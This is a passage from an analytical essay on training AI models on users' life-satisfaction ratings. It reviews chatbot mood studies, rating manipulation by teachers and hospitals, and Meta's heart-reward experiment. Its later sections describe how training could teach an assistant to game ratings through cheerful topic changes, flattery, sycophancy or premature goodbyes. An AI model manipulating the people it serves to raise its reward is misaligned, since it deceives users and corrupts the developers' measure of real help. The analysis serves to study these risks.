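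Even if reports of feelings and judgements of life are highly correlated across people, raising one won't necessarily raise the other. The National Academies cite a study in which dialysis patients' moods, reported over a week, were only slightly worse than those of healthy people. Yet people with serious kidney disease often say they would make great sacrifices to be well again. A developer who looked only at feelings would see little reason to help them get treatment.

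### Pleasant days and worthwhile difficulty

Suppose Ana's assistant helps her with her debt and her job search. The phone calls and interviews lower her average mood by 0.5 points for three months, and the results then raise it to 0.3 points above where it started. The gain would take another five months to make up for the loss. If the developer sampled her feelings only during the first three months, training would favour an assistant that talked her out of trying.

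A life evaluation could give the assistant credit sooner, because Ana can value her progress even on a bad day. Replication Index argues that the main difference between the measures is that life-satisfaction ratings let people apply their own idea of a good life, while measures of feelings assume that a good life is one that feels good. Measures of feelings also depend on which feelings the developer chooses. The National Academies report that European Americans tend to value excitement, while East Asians place more value on calm. A reward for excitement could lead an assistant to liven up people who would rather have a quiet evening.

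But a life evaluation also depends on comparisons that an assistant can change, and sampling people's feelings won't always reveal the change. For example, the woman's days grew calmer once she accepted a controlling partner.

A developer would therefore do better to collect both life evaluations and reports of feelings than to rely on one. If life evaluations rise while sampled feelings stay flat or fall, the assistant may have changed what people compare themselves with, or it may be helping them do something hard. The developer would have to read the conversations to find out which.

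| Measure | What an assistant would have to change | For how long | Is the change a benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life evaluation | Mood, the topic in mind or the standard of comparison | Minutes for mood or topic; a new standard may last | Not necessarily |
| One momentary rating | How the person feels when the question arrives | Minutes | Yes, but a brief one |
| "Yesterday" questions | The previous day, or how the person remembers it | Much of a day, or a short chat before the survey | Yes if the day was better; doubtful if only the memory was |
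| Day reconstruction | Many episodes, or the memory of them | Much of a day | Usually, for that day |
| Random sampling over weeks | Feelings at most times, or which prompts people answer | Weeks | Usually, but it may come at the expense of harder goals |

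## Do conversations with chatbots change users' mood?

Conversations with chatbots usually put people in a slightly better mood, but not for long. In a month-long experiment with about 2,000 people, a friendlier chatbot made users feel better after each conversation than a colder one did, but it didn't improve their emotional health. A few programmes based on psychological exercises have produced gains that lasted for weeks or months. Researchers have rarely asked people to rate their life satisfaction soon after a chat, although a developer who wanted to train on those ratings would need that evidence most.

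### Chatting and journaling

Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, compared talking with a chatbot to writing in a journal. In one group, 334 American adults had three conversations of about five minutes each with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4. In the other, 193 wrote journal entries for about a minute each. Both groups covered the same topics, including gratitude, a perfect day, guilt and a time when the person had felt very low. After each conversation or entry, people answered "How happy are you right now?" on a scale from 0 to 100.

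On nine of the 12 topics, people were happier after talking with the chatbot than after journaling. The difference was about 7 points larger for negative topics than for positive ones.

Heffner and colleagues compared ratings given afterwards, so their result doesn't show that the chatbot left people happier than when they started. Writing about a painful memory may have lowered the journal writers' mood, and the chatbot may mostly have helped people recover from a memory the researchers had just asked them to describe. Some of that recovery may have come with time, since the conversations took about five times as long as the journal entries.

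Heffner and colleagues also don't describe assigning people to the two groups at random. The chatbot users averaged 45 years old and 43% were women, while the journal writers averaged 37 and 62% were women. The result held after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, education and symptoms of depression. People's first messages to the chatbot also closely resembled the journal entries in length, tone and content, so the two groups seem to have approached the task similarly.

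Researchers in Singapore avoided comparing mismatched groups by having the same 150 students complain about a recent irritation to a chatbot in one session and in a Word document in another. The sessions were a week apart and in random order. PsyPost's *AI-assisted venting can boost psychological well-being, study suggests* reports a benefit from the chatbot.

### How users pick up the chatbot's tone

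To explain their result, Heffner and colleagues had a separate copy of GPT-4 score the tone of every message from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). The chatbot's tone followed the user's but was more positive in 90% of cases. If someone wrote about feeling low, the chatbot replied with sympathy and a little more hope, and the person's next message tended to be more positive too. With each exchange, users' tone rose by about 0.9 points on negative topics and fell by about 0.4 on positive ones.

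The researchers then tested whether they could predict people's happiness from how their messages differed from an expected tone. They compared the first message with a neutral score of 5, and later messages with the first. The first difference had more than twice the weight of the last, and those in between had less weight than either. If this model is right, an assistant could raise someone's mood more by getting them to start on a happy subject than by cheering them up after a sad one.

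People's messages can become more cheerful without their mood improving, though. *GenAI-DBT* (2026), a pilot study of mindfulness training, followed people for 30 days as they used one of two chatbots or a website. With the more structured chatbot, users' writing became more positive on average on every day with data, but their ratings of their own mood improved on only 66% of days. With the simpler chatbot, writing became more positive on 82% of days and mood ratings improved on 54%. People seem to pick up a chatbot's positive language more reliably than they start to feel better. A developer who estimated users' moods from their messages could therefore overestimate how much the conversations had helped.

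Mood ratings still improved more with the chatbots (by 0.9 and 0.7 points on an average day) than with the website (0.3 points). These are only descriptive figures from a small study.

### A friendlier model for four weeks

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether the effect of a pleasant conversation survives repetition. They had 2,028 UK adults talk with a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

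Kirk and colleagues controlled how friendly the model was by changing its internal calculations. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers as it works out what to write. The researchers trained another list, called a steering vector. Adding it to the model's numbers made the model seek a relationship with the user, and subtracting it made the model avoid one. Adding or subtracting half the vector had a weaker effect. The relationship-seeking versions joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had experiences of their own and showed a personal interest in the user. The avoiding versions were cold and formal. Written instructions could have produced similar behaviour, but users can often get a model to ignore its instructions, whereas they couldn't easily undo the steering.

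Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the model. They also randomly assigned half the people to discuss their health, career or relationships, and the other half to debate UK policy. Those assigned to personal topics rated their feelings before and after every conversation.

People who talked with a relationship-seeking model felt 2.53 points better on a 100-point scale than those who talked with an avoiding one, after adjusting for how they felt beforehand. Ratings fell by 0.12 points per session with the relationship-seeking models and by 0.04 with the avoiding ones, though the smaller decline could have been chance. The benefit therefore shrank with repeated sessions, from about 3.3 points in the first to 1.8 in the twentieth if the change was steady.

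Everyone talked with some version of the model, so these figures don't show how much the conversations improved mood compared with not using a chatbot. *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a study of stress management, has the same limitation. People felt better and calmer after sessions with either of its two chatbots, and the improvements were similar.

Kirk and colleagues also measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing before and after the month. The difference in emotional health between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. The experiment was large enough to rule out all but a very small average effect. The difference in social health, 0.04 standard deviations, was not statistically significant.

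### Enjoying it less and missing it more

After each conversation, people also rated the model itself from 0 to 100. On average over the month, they rated the relationship-seeking models 5.4 points more likeable and 7.4 points more engaging than the avoiding ones, but no more helpful. They preferred moderately relationship-seeking models to the most intense version. The difference in engagement fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, as people came to find the relationship-seeking models less engaging and the avoiding ones more so.

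Yet people became more attached. Each week they rated how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking models. It rose over the month with every version, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Over the same month, people came to feel less understood by the model. Attachment also grows in good friendships as the novelty fades, but friends usually come to understand each other better.

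To test behavior as well as survey answers, Kirk and colleagues told participants at the end of the study that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the model or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took up their own time. The 44% who said goodbye had reported much more sadness about the conversations ending than the others had (65.6 against 35.9). This suggests that the sadness ratings reflected more than a wish to be agreeable in a survey.

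The goodbyes are weaker evidence about friendliness. They were most common with the moderately friendly models but also fairly common with the coldest one, so the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models did not differ significantly on average. Some people may have said goodbye only to be polite. In a separate study, people who had only one conversation had about half the odds of saying goodbye, but Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

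Over the month, about 23% of people grew sadder about the conversations ending while enjoying them less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more would show this pattern. OpenAI counts users returning to ChatGPT as a sign of success, but people can keep returning to something they enjoy less and less.

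### Effects on other relationships

Talking with a chatbot can also change whom people want to talk to. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The share who would choose an AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25% to 32%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82% to 77% (people could choose both). Among those randomly assigned to talk about personal topics, the share choosing an AI rose from 32% to 43%, but it hardly changed among those assigned to impersonal topics.

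This was a new analysis of a trial that OpenAI and MIT first reported in 2025. The original analysis found that people who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to more use rather than the reverse. In a companion study of ordinary ChatGPT use, OpenAI found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations.

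More than half of the trial's 2,539 participants dropped out or did not meet the researchers' conditions, which included regular use. Those who remained may have liked the chatbot more than most users would. Shi and colleagues also measured what people said they would choose, which may differ from what they do.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who used a sycophantic chatbot, which flattered and agreed with them, became less satisfied with their real social lives than people who used a neutral one. People with the neutral chatbot felt better understood by the humans in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points, compared with only 0.13 points for people with the sycophantic chatbot. This smaller gap was associated with part of the loss of satisfaction, as we would expect if people were comparing their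 friends with the chatbot. They may also have thought worse of the other person after talking to the chatbot about a quarrel. When offered a choice of chatbots, 54.6% of people still picked the sycophantic one.

### Talking about problems

Some conversations make people feel worse at first. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 UK residents talk with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. They randomly assigned most people to get advice on their health, career or relationships, and a control group to chat about hobbies and interests. Everyone answered questions about mood and wellbeing before the conversation, immediately afterwards and two to three weeks later.

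Getting advice temporarily lowered people's wellbeing. About three quarters later said they had followed the advice, but by then their wellbeing was no different from that of people who had talked about hobbies. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, people who discussed personal topics for a month had slightly worse emotional health afterwards (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who debated policy.

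Rewarding an assistant for immediate ratings would therefore encourage it to change the subject, as in the earlier example of the user who had lost her job. On average, the people in this experiment would have lost little if the assistant had done so. But most of them were not in a crisis, and the advice may have helped a few of them a great deal without changing the average much. The quality of the advice also seems to matter. When Luettgau and colleagues gave the model detailed information about the user, participants reported higher wellbeing weeks later than those who had received less personal advice.

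### Gains that lasted

The best evidence of lasting benefits comes from programmes that give people something to do. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested an app called Flourish with 486 students at three American colleges. The app's chatbot asks users how they feel, talks with them briefly and suggests an activity, such as writing down three good things, going for a walk in nature or paying someone a compliment. The researchers gave a random half of the students the app for six weeks and put the rest on a waiting list.

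Students with the app reported more positive feelings than those on the waiting list by week four, and the difference grew to 0.33 standard deviations by week six. Their loneliness also fell faster and their sense of belonging rose. The app had no significant effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress. Part of the benefit came from preventing a decline in general psychological wellbeing, which slipped in the waiting-list group but held steady among students with the app.

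These results don't contradict those of Kirk and colleagues, who compared a friendly model with a colder one, whereas Cachia and colleagues compared an app with no app. Students given the app could have reported feeling better partly because they had received something and knew the researchers hoped it would help. Two of the researchers on the app study work for the company that makes the app, and a third advises the company and owns shares in it, although others without these ties recruited the students and collected the data.

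PsyPost's *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* reports the longest-lasting gains. People who used a digital programme improved more in wellbeing and life satisfaction than two comparison groups, and the gains were still there three months later. A passing good mood can't explain gains that last that long. The programme may have made people's lives better or changed the standard by which they judged their lives.

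The chatbot may not be essential to such gains. In *Can AI Deepen Gratitude?*, people who kept a gratitude journal had more positive feelings than a control group, whether or not an AI guided them.

### From a better mood to a higher life rating

None of this shows how much a cheerful chat would raise someone's answer to a life-satisfaction question. Heffner and colleagues asked the chatbot users about life satisfaction only before the conversations. Kirk and colleagues measured feelings immediately and wellbeing a month later.

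The closest experiment is Schöne, Salecha and colleagues' *Structured AI Dialogues Can Increase Happiness and Meaning in Life*, with 2,922 people. The researchers tested four chatbots, which led people through savouring a good experience, expressing gratitude to someone, thinking about what gave their life meaning, or retelling their life as a hero's journey. Compared with a control chatbot, all four improved mood and raised life satisfaction. The researchers describe the gains as short-term, but their summary doesn't give the size of the gains or the exact timing of people's answers. They also caution that the results don't apply to all emotional support from AI.

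A rough guess at the size of the effect is 0.11 standard deviations, or about a fifth of a rung on a ladder with a standard deviation of 2. That is the smallest difference that would pass a standard significance test if the five groups were equal in size, with about 580 people each. The true effect could be larger, or somewhat smaller if the researchers adjusted for people's earlier ratings.

These exercises closely resemble methods an assistant could use to manipulate ratings. The savouring chatbot, for example, has users go back over a good moment in detail, which is similar to the vivid recall that went with higher ratings in the 1985 experiments. Schöne and colleagues used the exercises openly to help people, but an assistant rewarded for ratings could learn to start one shortly before each survey.

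We have to estimate an ordinary friendly chat's effect on life satisfaction from its effect on mood. The 2.53-point mood difference that Kirk and colleagues found is about 0.25 points on a 0 to 10 scale. In the Swedish text-message study, a mood one point above normal went with a life-satisfaction rating about 0.35 points above normal. These figures suggest that a friendly model would raise life-satisfaction ratings by about 0.09 points more than a cold one. This estimate is probably too high, because mood may not explain all of the link in the Swedish study. But even half of it would match the 0.04-point gain calculated earlier for finding work for every unemployed user.

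The effect might also last longer with an assistant trained on life-satisfaction ratings. Kirk and colleagues kept each person's model at the same level of friendliness all month, and people got used to it. An assistant in training could switch to a new approach whenever the old one stopped raising ratings.

A developer could measure the effect directly by randomly assigning users to a cheerful conversation, an ordinary one or none, then asking some of them about life satisfaction immediately and others a week later. A gain that appeared only in the immediate answers would be part of C. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.09 points would take about 8,000 people in each group, far more than any of these experiments had, but a company with millions of users could easily run such a test.

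## What do people do when ratings decide their pay?

When ratings affect people's pay or careers, some find ways to raise their ratings without doing better work. The best evidence comes from colleges, where teachers' ratings fell after new rules made them grade more strictly. Experiments with chocolate and cookies are less convincing, and nobody has settled whether patient surveys led American doctors to prescribe more opioids.

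Many of the tactics are familiar from customer service. A car salesperson may ask a buyer for top marks, explain that anything less counts as a failure, or make sure that only happy customers get the survey. Such stories show that staff try these tactics, but not how much the tactics raise ratings.

Tactics in customer service, teaching and medicine change at least one of five things:

| What the tactic changes | Example | Evidence that it raises ratings |
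|---|---|---|
| Mood | Handing out chocolate before a course evaluation | Small experiments with conflicting results |
| The moment of asking | Holding the evaluation in a cheerful last class | Mostly anecdotes |
| Who is asked | Sending surveys only to satisfied customers | Simple arithmetic, if staff can tell who is satisfied |
| The meaning of the scale | Telling customers that 9 out of 10 is a failure | Anecdotes |
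| A sense of obligation | Grading generously, or saying that a low rating will cost someone a bonus | Good evidence on grading, but obligation may not be the reason |

### Choosing who answers and what a 10 means

Choosing who answers a survey can raise the average without changing anyone's opinion. Suppose half of a garage's customers would rate it 9 and half would rate it 5, so a complete survey would average 7. If staff send the survey to all the satisfied customers but only half of the others, the average becomes 7.7.

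Telling customers that a 9 is a failure can instead change what the numbers mean to them, as happened with the Tongan migrants on the wealth ladder. Someone who would have given 8 for good service may now give 10 without thinking any better of the service, because they have learned that the company treats an 8 as a complaint. The remark may also make customers feel obliged to help, since an honest 8 could cost the employee money. To separate these effects, a company could explain the scale to some customers, tell others only that the employee's bonus depends on the rating, and compare both groups with customers who were told neither.

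### Chocolate and cookies

In 2006, two psychology PhD students in Chicago, Robert Youmans and Benjamin Jee, tested whether chocolate would improve course evaluations. They chose chocolate because they had noticed that teachers often handed out treats around evaluation time, according to The Harvard Crimson (2007). The experiment involved 98 students in three courses. In half of the class sections, an experimenter passed round a bag of small chocolate bars before students filled in the form. The experimenter said the bars were left over from another event, so students had no reason to feel they owed the teacher anything.

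The blog post *A sweet way for teachers to improve* (2022) quotes average ratings of 4.07 with chocolate and 3.85 without, on a scale from 1 to 5. Youmans and Jee reported an effect of 0.33 standard deviations, which was only just statistically significant. If that were the true effect, a study of this size would detect it only slightly more than a third of the time. They also gave chocolate to whole sections, so other differences between the sections could explain some of the gap. A later paper, *Food or Thought?* (Wood, Kiggins and Kickham, 2016), found only a very slight effect of chocolate, which was not statistically significant.

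A German trial found a larger effect. It began with a lecturer at the University Hospital Münster who gave the same talk in summer and winter, brought chocolate only in December, and got better ratings in winter. Manuel Wenk, a colleague, told Tes that this made his team wonder about the chocolate (*Giving out biscuits improves teacher ratings*). The anecdote alone proves little, because summer and winter classes differ in many other ways.

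In *Availability of cookies during an academic course session affects evaluation of teaching*, Hessler, Pöpping, Wenk and colleagues (2018) randomly allocated 118 medical students to 20 groups and gave ten of the groups 500 grams of chocolate cookies during a class. All groups had the same teachers and course material. The students with cookies rated the teachers 0.68 standard deviations higher and the course 0.51 higher than the students without. They also gave the course material an average score of 10.1, compared with 8.4 from the students without cookies.

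These effects look large partly because the students mostly gave similar ratings. The total scores for the teachers and the course rose by only 3 to 4%. A blog post with the same title as the study, *Availability of Cookies During an Academic Course Session Affects Evaluation of Teaching*, gives a smaller effect of 0.38 and notes that the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance, which left them free to choose the version that looked best. Students also ate the cookies during the class, so some may have enjoyed it more.

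Mood should affect ratings of a single course less than ratings of life satisfaction, and the replications discussed earlier found an effect of only about 0.15 standard deviations on life satisfaction. A snack therefore probably raises course ratings by less than the German trial suggests.

When students are asked for ratings may matter too, but the evidence is thinner. Jee told The Sundial, a student newspaper, that teachers often hold evaluations in the last class of the term, when some also bring treats. He wanted students to fill in the forms in a controlled setting instead. He also expected a bad exam grade just before an evaluation to lower the ratings, but his experiment didn't test this.

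### Generous grades

Teachers who give higher grades tend to get higher ratings, but good teaching could explain both. A rule that forces some teachers to grade more strictly is a better test.

In 2004, Wellesley, a women's college near Boston, capped the average grade in most introductory and intermediate courses at a B+. Economics and most of the sciences already met this limit, so Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana (2014), in *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College*, could compare them with the departments that had to change. In those departments, grades fell by about a sixth of a letter grade relative to the others, and teachers' ratings fell by 0.11 points on a four-point scale. The share of evaluations that strongly recommended the teacher fell by about 5 percentage points, from 61%. Students had to submit an evaluation to see their grades promptly, and nearly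 all did, so a change in who answered can't explain the drop.

Students may have been punishing their teachers, or lower grades may have put them in a worse mood or led them to think they had learned less. The experiment therefore shows that strict grading lowers teachers' ratings, but not that generous grading raises them by making students feel obliged.

Other studies also suggest that higher grades lead to better evaluations. Gorry (2017), in *The impact of grade ceilings on student grades and course evaluations*, found that a strict limit on average grades (2.8 points) significantly lowered course evaluations, while a looser one (3.2 points) had a smaller effect that could have been chance. Berezvai, Lukáts and Molontay (2020) studied two Central European universities where students learned their final grades before rating the teacher. They estimated that raising a student's grade by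 one would raise that student's rating by 0.2 to 0.4 points.

Highly rated professors may not be better teachers. Butcher and colleagues cite a study of compulsory courses with randomly assigned classes, in which students who rated their professors more highly tended to do worse in later courses.

Teachers may also respond to what they believe about ratings, whether or not it is true. At Harvard, A's rose from 24% of all grades in 2005 to 60.2% in 2025. *Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College* (Claybaugh, 2025) reports that about half of the teaching staff surveyed said they could not give students the grades they had earned. Many thought that strict grading and heavy workloads would lower their ratings. But Harvard's analysis found that grades predicted ratings only slightly and workload didn't predict them at all. That analysis is weaker evidence than the Wellesley study, because grades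 that are mostly A's don't vary enough to reveal much. After Claybaugh's report, the share of A's fell to 53.4% in one term, and some teachers said their ratings had gone down, according to Fox News' *Harvard slashes grades nearly 7 percentage points after faculty crackdown*.

### Patient surveys and opioids

American hospitals must survey patients after they go home, using a standard questionnaire called HCAHPS. The results affect how much a hospital earns from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. The questionnaire used to ask how well staff had controlled the patient's pain, and critics said this encouraged doctors to prescribe opioids, which are effective but addictive painkillers.

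Several clinicians interviewed for *Clinical perspectives on hospitals' role in the opioid epidemic* said that linking payment to patient surveys had contributed to inappropriate opioid use. One hospital doctor recalled that nobody wanted a "not satisfied" on the pain question. But the clinicians also blamed an earlier campaign to treat pain as a "fifth vital sign", like pulse or temperature. *Perioperative Pain Management and Opioid Stewardship*, a guide for clinicians, adds that people at the time misunderstood how addictive opioids were. Doctors might therefore have overprescribed opioids even without the survey.

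It is also unclear whether opioids raise satisfaction. *A Multivariable Model of Parent Satisfaction, Pain, and Opioid Administration* reports that some studies of adults found no link between painkillers and satisfaction, while others linked better pain management to higher ratings of care. *Quality of Postoperative Pain Management in Orthopedic Patients* cites a study in which more opioid refills after joint replacement did not make patients more satisfied. It cites another in which patients who took more opioid pills were less satisfied, but they were also in more pain, which could explain both the higher use and the lower satisfaction.

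Bloom, Manjunath and colleagues (2021), in *Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy*, found no change in satisfaction scores after their hospital cut opioid prescriptions for keyhole hip surgery. However, only 25 of their 113 patients had surgery after the cut, so the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. Most of the effects in this section are smaller than that.

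Doctors who thought opioids raised the scores may have prescribed more of them even if they were wrong, just as Harvard's teachers may have given higher grades for little reward. The interviews suggest that some doctors felt pressure to prescribe, but can't show how many extra prescriptions they wrote.

The government acted without waiting for an answer. In April 2016, the AHA, which represents American hospitals, asked that the pain questions temporarily stop affecting payment, while hospitals kept asking them and publishing the scores. Later that year, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the survey, removed the pain questions from the payment formula. ASA's *CMS removes pain management questions from HCAHPS survey* (2016) quotes the agency's aim of removing "any financial pressure clinicians may feel to overprescribe".

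CMS then replaced the old questions with new ones about how staff had talked with patients about pain. Fierce Healthcare's *CMS proposes nixing pain-management questions from HCAHPS in response to opioid epidemic* reports that critics thought these could create the same pressure. A 2018 law required CMS to drop the new questions too, and it did so for patients discharged from October 2019. One of CMS's stated reasons was to avoid "any potential unintended consequences", so the decision doesn't show that the questions had increased prescribing. Removing them may also have had a drawback, because hospitals lost one incentive to treat pain properly.

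### Rules against influencing the answers

The hospital survey also has detailed rules against manipulation. Hospitals can hire an approved survey company or run the survey themselves under CMS's supervision. Either way, the survey goes to a random sample of patients, so staff shouldn't be able to choose who answers. According to HHS, the US health department, patients used to be surveyed between 2 and 42 days after discharge, and CMS has since added a week.

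CMS's *HCAHPS Quality Assurance Guidelines V19.0* (2024) bans several tactics seen in customer service. Staff can't tell patients that the hospital is hoping for a 10, suggest that it will benefit from high scores, offer rewards for taking part or wear buttons that say "10". They can't show patients the survey in advance or ask similar questions before patients go home. A poster saying "Our doctors and nurses always listen carefully to you" also breaks the rules, because it repeats the wording of the survey and "always" is the best possible answer. Staff may still ask, "What can we do to improve your care?"

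It is unclear how well these rules work. Random sampling should stop staff from picking happy patients, but only if the hospital provides a full list of the people it treated. CMS strongly encourages hospitals to do this, and requires those that leave patients out to report how many and why. CMS's *Addendum to the HCAHPS Quality Assurance Guidelines V19.0* (2026) requires organisations that survey patients online to include their own project staff among the recipients at least every three months, to check that the emails arrive properly. This check can reveal problems with the emails, but not what a nurse said to a patient before discharge.

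Some limits on review requests leave a similar gap. Apple lets an iPhone app show its standard rating request no more than three times a year. This stops an app from pestering people, but the developer can still choose to ask when they are likely to be happy, such as just after they win a game.

Colleges have mostly tried to restrict grades instead of protecting the evaluations. Wellesley's limit lowered grades, although they rose slightly above it after two years, and enrolment in the affected courses fell by nearly a fifth. *Changes to Wellesley College's Grading Policy* (Shennan, 2019) reports that the college dropped the limit from autumn 2019. Harvard's *A Proposal for Updating Grading Policies* (2026) argues that teachers need a common limit because those who resist grade inflation alone risk lower evaluations and fewer students. Harvard FAS's *Faculty decisively approve grading changes*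 reports that staff voted 458 to 201 to limit A's to 20% of each class plus four students, from autumn 2027.

### How an assistant differs from a teacher or a nurse

An assistant rewarded for life-satisfaction ratings would be in a similar position to these teachers and hospital staff, because its score would also come from the people it deals with. It could cheer them up before a survey, tell them what a 7 usually means, or make them feel that a low answer would be unkind. Even if the developer chose whom to survey, the assistant might affect who replied.

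People who ask for a 10 usually know what they are doing, and they may feel embarrassed, get tired of asking or worry about being caught. Some of the hospital rules are hard to apply to an assistant because they depend on intent. CMS tells hospitals to avoid activities "primarily intended to influence" how patients answer, but a trained assistant could raise ratings through conversations that nobody intended for that purpose. A developer would have to judge the assistant's behaviour by its effects.

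Teachers and doctors can also be wrong about what raises their ratings. If a teacher gave chocolate to one class of 30 and not to another, the average ratings would typically differ by about a quarter of a standard deviation by chance, enough to hide an effect of 0.15 standard deviations. With 100,000 conversations that used a tactic and 100,000 that didn't, the chance difference would typically be less than 0.005. An assistant trained on that many conversations could therefore drop tactics that people use only out of habit or false belief, and learn ones whose effects are too small for a teacher to notice.

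Unlike hospitals, developers can keep a record of every conversation. A search of the transcripts would quickly find an assistant that asked for a 10, but it could easily miss the friendly changes of subject described earlier.

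## How could training teach an assistant to influence the rating?

An assistant could learn to influence ratings through trial and error during training, even if it makes no plans and knows no psychology. User feedback has already taught chatbots to flatter people and to say goodbye too early. Nobody appears to have published a case of a model learning to raise life-satisfaction ratings, so the ways it might do so are either inferences from survey research or guesses.

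### Selection without a plan

A language model picks its words partly at random, so on the day of a survey it might ask one user about their weekend and go straight to another user's tax question. If users who talk about their weekend give slightly higher ratings, training on those ratings will make the model ask about weekends slightly more often in the next batch of conversations.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that this process follows an equation that biologists use for natural selection:

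change in a trait's average level = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is how strongly a reply shows the trait, and ω is the reply's probability after a training update divided by its probability before. The covariance, Cov, is positive if replies that show more of the trait tend to gain probability.

Suppose that the assistant asks about the weekend in 10% of conversations before a survey, and that each update raises the odds of it asking by 5%. After about 45 updates, it will ask in half of the conversations. Starting from 1%, reaching half would take about 94 updates. But a remark that the model never makes can't become more common, because no rating follows it.

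Training can also strengthen a trait that merely tends to occur alongside whatever earns the reward. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic questions with four possible answers, telling it which answer another person had suggested and rewarding it only for correct answers. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. It did not pick up this habit when they were right 25% of the time or less, which is no better than guessing.

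Mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's responses rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, because a reward used to train its "Nerdy" personality happened to favour metaphors about creatures, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and further training spread the habit to other personalities. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that the company removed the reward, but had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. A habit that raised life-satisfaction ratings could likewise spread from the conversations before a survey to other conversations.

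Life-satisfaction ratings would produce many misleading associations, because satisfied people talk about different things than dissatisfied people do. Suppose a developer trains a second model to predict ratings from conversations and uses its predictions as the reward. People who can afford holidays may be more satisfied on average, so the second model might score talk of holidays highly. The assistant could then learn to bring up holidays with people who can't afford them, even if this made them feel worse.

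### Why quick effects may come first

Real help also raises ratings, so training can reinforce it too, but its effect may be much harder to distinguish from noise. Suppose ratings on the Cantril ladder have a standard deviation of 2 rungs. Turning the conversation to a happy subject adds 0.3 of a rung through C, the effect of the conditions of asking. Better debt advice adds an average of 0.03 of a rung to L, the person's usual judgement of their life, by the time of the survey. Both effect sizes are invented, but the second could easily be this small if few users have debts, fewer follow the advice and the benefits take months.

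A common rule of thumb gives the number of people a test needs for about an 80% chance of detecting an effect:

people per group = 16 × (SD / effect)²

Detecting the effect of the happy subject would take about 711 people per group. Detecting the effect of the debt advice would take about 71,111, because an effect a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many people to detect.

Training can change the model even when a difference in ratings isn't statistically significant, but noise still slows learning. If a batch contains 1,000 ratings with a habit and 1,000 without, the two averages will typically differ by about 0.09 of a rung by chance. An effect of 0.3 would push the model toward the habit in nearly every batch, while an effect of 0.03 would do so in only about 63% of batches. The smaller benefit could still add up over many batches, but the assistant would probably have learned to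 bring up the happy subject long before then.

Training might find real help before it finds a way to lift people's mood, if the help has a larger effect on the rating and the survey comes late enough to record it. In the earlier example, help like Ana's raised the average rating by 0.2, and detecting that would take only 1,600 people per group. Detecting the effect of a cheerful chat that added 0.1 would take 6,400. Even if training found the help first, it could go on to find the chat as well.

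Training is also difficult because real help takes time to work. *EIBench* (2026), a project on training models for emotional conversations, points out that a single reward at the end of a conversation can't show which replies improved or worsened the user's state. A rating that covers three months of conversations would make this even harder to tell. *EIBench* adds a reward for each reply that leaves a simulated user, played by another program, less upset or more willing to engage. This should speed up learning, but it could also discourage a painful question that leads to something useful later.

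Training can easily teach an assistant to offer encouragement because it suits many situations. *RLVER* (2025) trained models on emotion scores from simulated users. One version of these users could respond well to general encouragement even when a reply did not address what they had come for.

### Meta's heart reactions

Meta has tested this kind of training on a large scale with real users. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can put a heart on a reply, and do so for about one reply in 1,000. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose hearts as a reward partly because new users who left them were more likely to be active in their second week.

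Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give a reply a heart, using a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in how often users left hearts. They then trained three versions of a model with different weights on the predicted hearts but the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3). In a live test, each version answered at least a million messages.

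| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The model trained on hearts said "bye" more often because people tend to leave a heart as they finish a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one case, the model answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing them a wonderful day. The aggressive version repeatedly said goodbye to someone typing gibberish.

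The goodbyes probably brought Meta few extra hearts. Even if every added "bye" doubled a reply's chance of getting a heart, this would explain only about two percentage points of the 28% rise. Most of the rise probably came from a more cheerful tone, and the rise was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The goodbyes seem to have spread because the chatbot learned from the reward model's scores, and the reward model scored goodbyes highly. It had predicted users' behaviour very well before this training, so predicting life-satisfaction ratings well wouldn't make a reward model safe to train on either.

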